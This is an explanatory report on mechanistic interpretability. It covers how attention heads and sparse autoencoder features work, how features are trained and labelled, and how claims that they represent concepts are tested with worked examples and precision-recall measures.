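# What sparse autoencoder features and attention heads represent, and how such claims are tested

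## Features, attention heads and the claim that they represent something

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by examining its internal computations. Many of its findings are claims that a particular part of the network represents a particular concept. For instance, *Towards Monosemanticity*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, split one layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 "features" and reported that separate features represent DNA sequences, legal language, HTTP requests, Hebrew text and nutrition statements. Other researchers make similar claims about attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another.

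Judging a claim that a feature or attention head represents something takes some knowledge of how features and heads work, and some care with the word "represents". Researchers use the word for anything from a correlation to a working part of the model's computation.

### From tokens to a prediction

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary, which typically has tens of thousands of entries. The same word can be split into tokens differently in different contexts. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which can be one token after a space but two tokens, "R" and "alph", without one.

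The model first converts each token into a vector, its embedding. This is the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. A layer consists of an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of layer $\ell$ as

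$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at each position into one score per vocabulary entry, and the model converts those scores into probabilities. GPT-3 has 96 layers.

Each attention block and MLP adds its output to the vector, so the vector at any depth is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier blocks and MLPs. A researcher can therefore isolate or subtract one component's contribution. Most experiments in this field depend on this additive structure.

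The MLP computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of the inner vector $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$ is a neuron, and its value on a given input is its activation. One row of $W_1$ fixes the pattern in the residual stream that excites the neuron, and one column of $W_2$ fixes what the neuron adds back when it is active. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, then, the neurons so far outnumber the dimensions through which they pass on their results by a hundred to one.

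### Inside one attention head

An attention block contains several heads, which work in parallel and each add their own output to the residual stream. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. The head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i.$$

These vectors are short, often 64 or 128 entries. To update position $i$, the head compares that position's query with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and turns the resulting scores into weights:

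$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},$$

with $d$ the length of the query. The weights are positive and sum to one. If only two positions are available and their scores are 2 and 0, they get weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. The head then averages the values with these weights and maps the result back into the residual stream with a fourth matrix:

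$$\mathrm{out}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j.$$

Substituting the definitions shows that the four matrices only ever act in pairs:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^\top (W_Q^\top W_K)\, x_j, \qquad \mathrm{out}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\, x_j.$$

The query-key part, $W_Q^\top W_K$, determines which positions the head attends to, and the output-value part, $W_O W_V$, determines what it copies from them. Elhage and colleagues point out that the two are separable because the rest of the head's computation is linear once the attention weights $A$ are held fixed.

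The separation between a head's query-key and output-value parts limits which predictions it can make. Elhage and colleagues studied very small transformers with a single attention layer and no MLPs, where a head can raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". A head that does both must also raise the probability of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at". The query-key part directs attention from "in" or "at" back to "keep", and the output-value part then raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay", because its output depends only on the word "keep". In slightly larger models, the team often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words, rather than the words themselves. This information helps the model choose pronouns and conjugate verbs.

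A statement like "this head represents plurality" could mean two things, and either could be true without the other. The head might attend to plural words, which is a fact about its query-key part, or it might write the information "plural" into the current position, which is a fact about its output-value part.

### Neurons that respond to several things

For the rest of the network, the obvious place to look for concepts is the single neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which each neuron fires for only one visual property, such as the colour red, a left-facing curve or a dog's snout. Some neurons in vision models come close to this, but such neurons seemed rare in large language models.

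What researchers found instead were polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. One neuron in an image classifier responds to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. One in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Barez and colleagues add a causal condition to the definition: changing the neuron's activation must also affect the model's behaviour on both concepts. Either way, knowing that the neuron is active does not tell a researcher which of its concepts is present. (Barez and colleagues also cite recent work in which MLP neurons look more readable than this picture suggests.)

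Another problem with using neurons as the unit is that the residual stream has none. Nothing in the architecture singles out its individual coordinates. Rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's outputs unchanged but change what each coordinate represents. In an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes special, or a "privileged basis". This makes concepts more likely to line up with neurons but does not guarantee that they do.

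### Concepts as directions

The usual response is to look for directions in the space of activations, of which the neuron axes are only a few. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to a direction $\phi$ and that an activation vector is roughly a sum of such directions, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present:

$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, \phi_i.$$

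The best-known illustration of the hypothesis that concepts are represented as directions comes from word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near that for "queen". If the hypothesis holds, researchers could measure a concept simply by projecting the activations onto its direction, and strengthen it by adding more of that direction.

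Elhage and colleagues also expect representations to be linear because a neuron starts with a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a concept stored along a direction in one step, whereas the network would need extra layers for other formats. Only the map from the coefficients $\alpha_i$ to activations has to be linear, so the map from text to the coefficients can be arbitrarily complicated.

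Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, which says that linear features are the best way to represent every concept, from a weak version, which says this of only some concepts. The weak version has considerable support, since simple linear classifiers recover many concepts from activations, and adding a single direction often changes behaviour in the expected way. The strong version has several documented counterexamples, so it is safer to treat linearity as an approximation that holds in some cases.

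### More directions than dimensions

A space of $n$ dimensions can have at most $n$ directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably represents far more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, the network fits them in by using directions that overlap slightly. The number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with the dimension, so a large model has plenty of room. The overlap causes interference, because a reading along one direction picks up a little of every other active direction that overlaps with it.

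*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest useful case, which has three feature directions in a plane, each at 120 degrees to the others. Each direction has length 1, and the inner product of any two is −½. The stored vector is the sum of the active directions, each scaled by its feature's value. Projecting that vector onto a feature's direction and applying a ReLU reads the feature back.

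| Active features | Projections onto the three directions | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First at 1 | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second at 1 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| First at 1, second at 0.4 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| All three at 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one of the three features is active, the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it, so two dimensions can represent all three features exactly. When two are equally active, each reads at half its true strength. If one is much weaker than the other, the weaker one reads as zero. When all three are equally active, they cancel to the zero vector, and no readout can distinguish this from no features being active.

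How well this works depends on how often features are active at the same time. Suppose each of the three is active on 1 percent of inputs, independently of the others. Then two or more are active on only about 1 percent of the inputs where any is active. If each is active half the time, that figure rises to 57 percent and the scheme is nearly useless. Superposition is therefore practical when features are *sparse*, meaning that they are usually zero.

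The same example shows how polysemantic neurons could arise. If the first direction lies along the horizontal axis and each axis is treated as a neuron, the horizontal neuron's value changes with all three features, and the vertical neuron's value changes with two of them.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. Their toy network compresses a list of artificial feature values $x$ into fewer dimensions with a matrix $W$ and is trained to reconstruct the list as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$, with larger penalties for errors on the more important features. With two dimensions and five features that were nearly always active, the network stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero on 80 percent of inputs, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five,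 as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network stored only as many features as it had dimensions, however sparse the features were.

That establishes superposition in toy networks. For large language models it remains a hypothesis, and polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for it than they seem, because they can arise without it. Shi and colleagues give the simplest example, in which two features lie at right angles, each along its own neuron. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles and the features don't interfere with each other. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and others in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough of them for every feature to have its own.

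### Two meanings of "feature"

Like the research literature, this report has so far used the word "feature" both for something inside the network and for a property of the input. The philosopher Iwan Williams collected examples in a 2024 post, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that "neural networks consist of meaningful, understandable features", which puts features inside the network. In the same paper, they described neurons recognising "dog related features, including heads", which are in the picture. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a feature is usually a property of the input, like the colour red, but occasionally a curve detector or a direction.

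*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends that interpretability researchers use two standard terms from the philosophy of mind. The *vehicle* is the internal part or pattern of activity that represents something, and the *content* is what it represents, such as an object, property or category. If a direction in a language model's activations represents the Golden Gate Bridge, the direction is the vehicle and the bridge is the content.

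Content and vehicles raise separate research questions. A question about content is whether a language model represents facts about the world or only which words tend to occur together. Researchers studying vehicles ask whether the model's representations line up with neurons or with other directions. A researcher can be right about one and wrong about the other, for example by finding a direction that the model does use but misidentifying what it represents.

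Definitions of "feature" differ in how much they assume about what a feature represents. For Barez and colleagues, a feature associated with a concept is a geometric structure whose activation both predicts the concept and has a causal bearing on it. By that standard, a direction that merely correlates with a concept is not a feature of it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use "feature" to mean just a subspace of the activations, and leave its meaning to be settled by evidence. Their usage better suits the field's most common tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small second network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of numbers, most of them zero. An "SAE feature" is one entry in that list together with its direction. It is at best a candidate for representing a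 concept, because calling it a feature does not imply that it matches one.

### What the claim requires

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) sets two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept C: the part activates on instances of C, and removing or altering it takes away or changes C's role in the prediction. These conditions are sensible, but as worded, a part that is active on every input also meets the first. A fuller list comes from neuroscience, where researchers have debated such claims for much longer.

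Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, sort the evidence for representation into four kinds, using the example of the fusiform face area, a brain region that many researchers believe represents faces. Its activity should carry information about faces (*sensitivity*), vary mostly because of faces (*specificity*), stay the same when lighting or position changes (*invariance*), and be used by the rest of the brain (*functionality*). For a language model, this means showing that the part responds to C, that it does not respond to other things, and that the model uses it as a signal of C.

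Responding to C is the easiest to show. Pohl and colleagues measure it as $I(s;r)/H(s)$, the share of the uncertainty about the concept $s$ that the response $r$ removes. A value of 1 means one can infer the concept from the response without error.

But a high value can also come from something else that happens to accompany C. Their example is an experiment on how the brain represents the ripeness of apples. If all the ripe apples in the experiment are red and all the unripe ones are green, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. Including apples that are still green when ripe would expose the mistake. Similarly, a direction that is active on "dogs", "tables" and "ideas" might represent plural nouns, or just words that end in *s*. To distinguish the two, a test set needs words such as "children", a plural that doesn't end in *s*, or the verb "runs", which does.

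Even well-measured correlations can leave open which concept is represented. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) mentions cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Judged by correlation alone, such a cell represents an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and an element of a texture, all at once. Correlation also doesn't determine what counts as an error. If the direction above is active on "runs", it could be misrepresenting a verb as a plural or correctly representing a final *s*. Jacqueline Harding's 2023 criteria for language models include the possibility of misrepresentation alongside information and use. *Representation in large language models* (2025) reviews these criteria but rejects the misrepresentation criterion. Philosophers disagree about what fixes the content in such cases.

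Information can be present in a network without being used by any later computation. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with refusal, a chat model's declining to answer a harmful request. If a simple classifier, called a *probe*, can predict from one layer's activations whether the model will refuse, then refusal is decodable from that layer. The layer may still not compute refusal, since an earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the outcome. A probe can also fail when the information is present. Shi and colleagues analyze two sparse features stored in opposite directions along a single line. The best linear readout never accounts for more than half the variance of each feature, while a readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly.

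Researchers test whether a model uses a component by intervening on it. *Ablation* removes the component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero, and measures what changes in the output. *Activation patching* replaces the component's activation on one input with its activation from another input, and measures how much the output shifts toward the other input's output. If refusals drop when a researcher ablates a direction, the direction matters to refusal on the prompts in that test. Joshi and colleagues caution that this does not make the direction *the* refusal mechanism, since other routes may lead to the same behaviour, and that the result may not hold for a new kind of prompt.

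Published claims often go further than this. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them, and found that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. That figure depends on how they ranked verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some authors surely use loosely. They attribute the mismatch more to an immature vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

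## Extracting features with a sparse autoencoder and labelling them

A sparse autoencoder gives researchers a long list of candidate features without requiring them to specify concepts in advance. The features come without names. To name one, a person or a language model then reads the text that activates it and describes what the passages have in common.

### Training the autoencoder

Researchers first choose a place in the model and record the activations there on a large amount of text. For *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic recorded 8 billion vectors from the MLP layer of a one-layer transformer. Later projects used the residual stream of much larger models. For *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues chose the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model, because they expected abstract features there. *Scaling and evaluating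 sparse autoencoders* (2024), by Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, used a point five-sixths of the way through GPT-4.

The SAE processes one activation vector $x$ at a time, without the text it came from. It has $m$ features, usually many more than $x$ has entries, and consists of an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

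For each feature, the encoder takes a weighted sum of the entries of $x$, adds a bias and applies the ReLU to get the feature's activation, $f_i(x)$. The decoder multiplies each activation by that feature's direction $d_i$ and adds the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The encoder weights therefore determine when a feature is active, and $d_i$ is the direction that an active feature adds to the reconstruction.

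Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average of

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|_2$$

over the recorded vectors. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, known as an L1 penalty, grows with the total activation, so it pushes most activations to zero. The researcher sets its weight, $\lambda$. Without the factor $\|d_i\|_2$, training could reduce the penalty for free by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate.

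This loss has no term for whether features match concepts. The hope that they will rests on the linear representation and superposition hypotheses. If both hold, the autoencoder can rebuild the model's activations with a low loss by finding the directions the model itself uses. As with the three features in a plane, this works only if few of those directions are active at once.

Stronger algorithms for finding such directions exist, but Bricken and colleagues worried that these algorithms might recover features the model could not access. An SAE's encoder, by contrast, has about the same computational power as one of the model's own MLP layers.

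### One vector by hand

Elhage and colleagues' toy network stored four features in two dimensions as two pairs of opposite directions. Suppose an SAE has learned such a dictionary, with directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$, and uses the same directions as its encoder weights. For the activation vector $x = (2, 0.3)$, the encoder's weighted sums are 2, 0.3, −2 and −0.3. Suppose also that only the first feature is present and the 0.3 is interference.

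With all biases at zero, the ReLU gives activations of 2, 0.3, 0 and 0. The reconstruction is perfect, but the second feature is active when it shouldn't be. An encoder bias of −0.5 removes this false activation but also lowers the first feature's activation from 2 to 1.5. The table compares these two results with the ideal answer, with $\lambda = 1$. The last column replaces the L1 penalty with an L0 penalty, which counts the active features.

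| Feature activations | Squared error | Error plus L1 penalty | Error plus L0 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0.3, 0, 0 | 0 | 2.30 | 2.00 |
| 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.09 | 2.09 | 1.09 |
| 1.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.34 | 1.84 | 1.34 |

Under the L1 penalty, the best of the three answers gives the true feature three-quarters of its real strength. Researchers call this systematic underestimation shrinkage, and Templeton and colleagues believed it significantly harmed their SAEs. The L0 penalty favours the right answer but is awkward to train with, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the number of active features the same, so the penalty usually provides no gradient to train on.

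### Other ways to enforce sparsity

Newer designs determine which features are active separately from how active they are. The TopK SAE of Gao and colleagues keeps the $k$ largest weighted sums for each token and sets the rest to zero. In the example, $k = 1$ gives the ideal answer. Because this rule fixes the number of active features, the loss needs no sparsity penalty. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of active features, however much information its activation vector contains.

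Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) relaxed this constraint in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*. For a batch of $B$ tokens, BatchTopK keeps the $B \times k$ largest feature activations in the whole batch, so $k is only the average number of features per token. One of their SAEs used a single feature on some tokens and more than 80 on others. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the selection across the batch, because otherwise a token's features would depend on which other tokens were in its batch. Every SAE in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK to enforce sparsity.

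*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate threshold $\theta_i$ for each feature. Weighted sums below the threshold become zero, and those above it stay unchanged. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 would remove the 0.3 and keep the 2. The team trained these SAEs with the L0 penalty directly. They got around the missing gradient by using the weighted sums close to a threshold to estimate how the *average* loss would change if that threshold moved slightly.

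The best design depends on the measure. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU on both models they tested, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma, however, JumpReLU usually degraded the model's predictions less when the reconstruction replaced the original activations.

### Choosing the width and the sparsity

The researcher also chooses the number of features, or width. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, all with fewer than 300 active on an average token. Wider SAEs had features for rarer concepts. As a rule of thumb, a concept was more likely than not to have its own feature once its frequency in the training data reached about one over the number of working features. By that rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs an SAE with about a billion working features.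 Even the widest SAE had features for only about 60 percent of London's boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list them all. The reconstruction may still include the missing boroughs, because a combination of broader features can identify a specific thing.

Many features in a wide SAE are dead, meaning that they do not activate once in a large sample of text. In the 34-million-feature SAE, 65 percent were dead over a sample of 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues reduced the share to 7 percent in a 16-million-feature SAE, mainly by initializing the encoder better and adding a loss term that uses dead features to model the remaining error.

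Greater width also changes the features that a smaller SAE had already found. One change is feature splitting, in which several more specific features replace a single one. The 1-million SAE had one feature for San Francisco, the 4-million SAE had two, and the 34-million SAE had eleven. A more troublesome change is feature absorption, in which a general feature stops responding to some of the cases it should cover. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 features had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". With 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer responded to "Lily", which now had its own feature. The new feature's direction can already include the "female" part, so activating the general feature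 as well would only make the code less sparse. A researcher looking only at the general feature might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat "Lily" as a female name.

Their remedy, the Matryoshka SAE, is named after Russian nesting dolls. It puts the features in a fixed order and adds up the reconstruction errors for several prefixes of the list:

$$\sum_{m' \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\| x - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i=1}^{m'} f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\|_2^2.$$

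If $\mathcal{M}$ contains 1,000 and 10,000, for instance, the first 1,000 features must reconstruct $x$ as well as possible on their own. No later feature can supply the "female" part of "Lily" in that reconstruction, so the first 1,000 tend to stay general. In tests on Gemma 2 2B, this reduced absorption substantially and made reconstruction slightly worse. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that some absorption remains.

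The sparsity level involves a similar trade-off. Gao and colleagues found that simple token patterns described features better when fewer features were active per token. With more active features, the SAE recovered categories chosen in advance, such as sentiment, better, though only up to a point. They also noted that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a feature for every possible vector. Such an SAE would explain nothing, so good reconstruction from few features is weak evidence that the features are meaningful.

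### Writing and scoring a label

To label a feature, researchers run a large body of text through the model and the SAE and collect the passages where the feature is most active. They show these passages to a language model, with the activation marked at each token, and ask for a short description to use as the label. To test the label, they give a language model only the label and some new passages, and ask it to predict how active the feature will be at each token. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

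Bricken and colleagues did this with Claude, using 60 passages of nine tokens for each feature, or 540 predictions. The predictions were significantly better for SAE features than for neurons. The team also tested whether the labels matched the features' effects on the output, by giving Claude a label and asking whether the feature makes a given token more likely. Claude was right 74 percent of the time on average for features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Such scores also need to be compared with those for features from randomised models, which can be almost as high.

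A high score doesn't guarantee an accurate label either. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "the word *stop*" covers all these cases, so it scores well on passages that activate the feature. The mistake appears only in passages such as "the bus stop", where the label applies but the feature is inactive. The label has good recall but poor precision. The problem gets worse in wider SAEs, whose features are more specific. Labels can also be too narrow, or hold for English text but fail in other languages.

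Measuring precision with a large language model takes a lot of compute, so Gao and colleagues used a method that needs less and describes features as token patterns. It finds the shortest stretch of text that still activates the feature, then replaces its tokens one at a time to see which ones matter. For one feature, the resulting pattern had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so the feature was nearly always active where the pattern occurred, but the pattern missed almost half of the feature's activations. For another feature, both figures were around 0.05. No short string of tokens captures that feature, though it may still represent something.

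A different kind of label comes from a feature's effect on the output. Multiplying the feature's direction by the model's output matrix gives a score for each word in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring words serve as the label. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows a feature whose top words include "Food", "foods" and "products", and which is active in a passage about cooking starch. In this example, the label based on outputs agrees with the one based on the text that activates the feature. The survey cites evidence that when the two differ, labels based on outputs are more useful for controlling what a model writes.

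All of these methods start with a feature and look for a concept that matches it. *ESSI* (Baker, 2026), a paper on image generators, distinguishes this from starting with a concept and looking for matching features. Searching machine-written labels is a quick way to attempt the second task, but it can only find features whose labels mention the concept.

### What the strongest examples hide

A feature matches its label most consistently in the passages that activate it most strongly. Bricken and colleagues measured this for a feature that responds to Arabic script, which is easy to check because the characters identify the script. Arabic made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens that activated the feature. That figure was 98 percent where the feature was strongly active and 25 percent where it was barely active.

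Templeton and colleagues saw the same pattern when they had Claude 3 Opus rate how well passages fitted a feature's label, on a scale from 0 to 3. Strong activations of their Golden Gate Bridge feature were nearly all references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges and tourist attractions. They offer several explanations, but the ratings alone aren't enough to choose between them. Activation strength could reflect the model's confidence, or how typical an example is. Alternatively, the SAE may have separated the features imperfectly, other features may be interfering, or the label may be slightly wrong.

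To avoid judging features only by their best examples, Bricken and colleagues divided each feature's range of activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled from each. One author then scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were features and which were neurons. The median feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the scorer couldn't form a hypothesis about it. Stronger activations were again more consistent with the label. Sampling the whole range gives better evidence than a gallery of top passages, though the scores are one person's judgement of a small sample.

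The usual defence is that weak activations matter less because they affect the output less. This is close to a mathematical fact in a one-layer model, where a feature's effect on the output scores is roughly proportional to its activation. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is only heuristic in deeper models.

Passages that activate a feature also can't show where it fails to respond. The Arabic feature was often inactive on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, because a different Arabic feature was active there. A researcher can find such gaps automatically for a script, but it is much harder to collect a fair sample of the text that should activate a feature for an abstract concept. Templeton and colleagues left this largely to future work.

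### From a toy model to Claude

*Towards Monosemanticity* was mainly an existence proof. It focused on four features, which respond to Arabic script, DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits), because simple rules can identify these kinds of text. None of these features matched a single neuron. For example, the neuron most correlated with the Arabic feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) developed the approach independently around the same time in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

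Templeton and colleagues showed that the method could work on a large commercial model, which had been unclear. The features they reported were far more abstract than scripts and file formats. Besides the Golden Gate Bridge feature, they found features for individual people and countries, brain science, transport infrastructure, inner conflict, deception and sycophancy. The bridge feature was the most active one on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and it responded to pictures of the bridge even though the SAE was trained only on text. When they forced the feature to a high value, the model began to identify itself as the bridge.

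Their study of a "code error" feature shows how further tests can refine a label. The feature was active on the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in a Python program, so it might have represented typos in general or mistakes in Python specifically. It was also active on the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it wasn't specific to Python. It was inactive on "rihgt" in an English sentence, so it wasn't a general typo feature. It was also active on division by zero, which involves no misspelling. The label "errors in code" fits all of these results, but the top passages alone might not have suggested it.

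The team picked most of these examples because they were easy to interpret or interesting. For a fairer comparison, they scored the labels of 100 random features and 100 random neurons, and the feature labels again scored significantly better on average. They also warned against drawing strong conclusions from the safety-related features. A model trained on many stories about betrayal will probably have a feature for betrayal, whether or not it would ever betray anyone.

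Training SAEs at this scale is expensive, so many researchers now start from a published set. Google DeepMind has released SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models (Gemma Scope) and Gemma 3 models (Gemma Scope 2). Users can look up individual features on Neuronpedia, a public website. A feature's page typically shows passages with the activating tokens highlighted, the words the feature makes more and less likely, and a histogram of its activations. Before relying on a feature's label, it is worth checking the histogram and the passages that activate the feature only weakly.

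### What the reconstruction leaves out

Even perfect feature labels describe only the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, not the difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. The SAEs trained by Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, so up to 35 percent could be unexplained.

Variance is a poor guide to importance, since a small part of the activation could matter a great deal to the output. Researchers therefore also replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$ while the model is running and measure how much worse its predictions become. A common way to report the result is the fraction of the loss recovered,

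$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}},$$

where $L_{\text{model}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when zeros replace the activations. Bricken and colleagues recovered 79 percent with their main SAE and 94.5 percent with a much wider and less sparse one.

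These percentages can make an SAE look better than it is, because setting the whole residual stream to zero damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. The 16-million-feature SAE of Gao and colleagues scored 98.2 percent on this measure, but substituting its output into GPT-4 raised the loss to that of a model trained with only 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The compute comparison gives a much better sense of how much the features missed.

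Making SAEs wider reduces their error, but perhaps only up to a point. Gao and colleagues fitted their error curves much better by assuming that some error would remain at any width. Part of the activation may be noise or have a structure that sparse directions can't capture. Templeton and colleagues suspected that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all of Claude 3 Sonnet's features, and thought that finding the rest with their method would take more compute than training the model had.

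### Features that are active much of the time

SAEs also learn some features that aren't sparse. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) defines a dense feature as one that is active on more than 10 percent of tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report fewer than 80 of these in an SAE with 131,000 features, or less than 0.06 percent. But each one contributes to a large share of all reconstructions, and the passages that activate it most strongly often have nothing obvious in common, which made dense features easy to dismiss as a by-product of training.

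Sun and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense features from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned very few dense features. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary features, the new SAE learned dense features again. Dense features therefore come from the model's activations rather than the SAE's training, although this doesn't show that each of them has a meaning.

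Many dense features come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. This makes sense if they represent quantities that can be positive or negative, because an SAE feature's activation can't go below zero, so each such quantity needs two features. Some dense features track how far the current token is from the start of a sentence or paragraph, which is relevant at every token. Others affect the first letter of the next token. One of these is active on 16 percent of tokens, and 98 of the 100 output tokens it affects most begin with R. One pair of opposite features tracks how uncertain the model's next prediction is.

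The hardest features to label seem to change their meaning from one text to another. One pair of opposite features separated facts about casinos from a search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues strengthened one feature or the other while Gemma continued a text, then asked a language model which feature's examples the continuation resembled. The answer was "unclear" in about 4 percent of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 71 percent when they came from other texts. The researchers suggest that the pair marks whichever topic is currently active, much as a pronoun refers to different people in different sentences, but they can't rule out that it represents a general property that nobody has managed to describe. If the pair does mark the active topic, no fixed label could be correct for either feature.

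## Checking a feature against a concept or category

To test whether a feature picks out a category, researchers take examples that people or a reliable rule have sorted into members and non-members, and check which ones activate the feature.

### Precision and recall

Let $A$ be the set of examples that belong to the category and $F$ the set that activates the feature. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, score features with two standard measures:

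$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap F|}{|F|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap F|}{|A|}.$$

Precision is the share of the feature's activations that fall on members of the category. Recall is the share of members that activate the feature.

Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 passages mention a dog. A "dog" feature is active on 250 passages, and 200 of those mention a dog. Its precision is 200/250, or 80 percent, and its recall is 200/1,000, or 20 percent. Someone who reads only those 250 passages may well accept the label, because most of them mention a dog and the reader never sees the 800 other dog passages that the feature misses.

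The $F_1$ score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$. It stays close to the lower of the two, and for the dog feature it is 0.32. Accuracy would be misleading here because using the feature to classify passages is correct 91.5 percent of the time, while labeling every passage "no dog" is correct 90 percent of the time.

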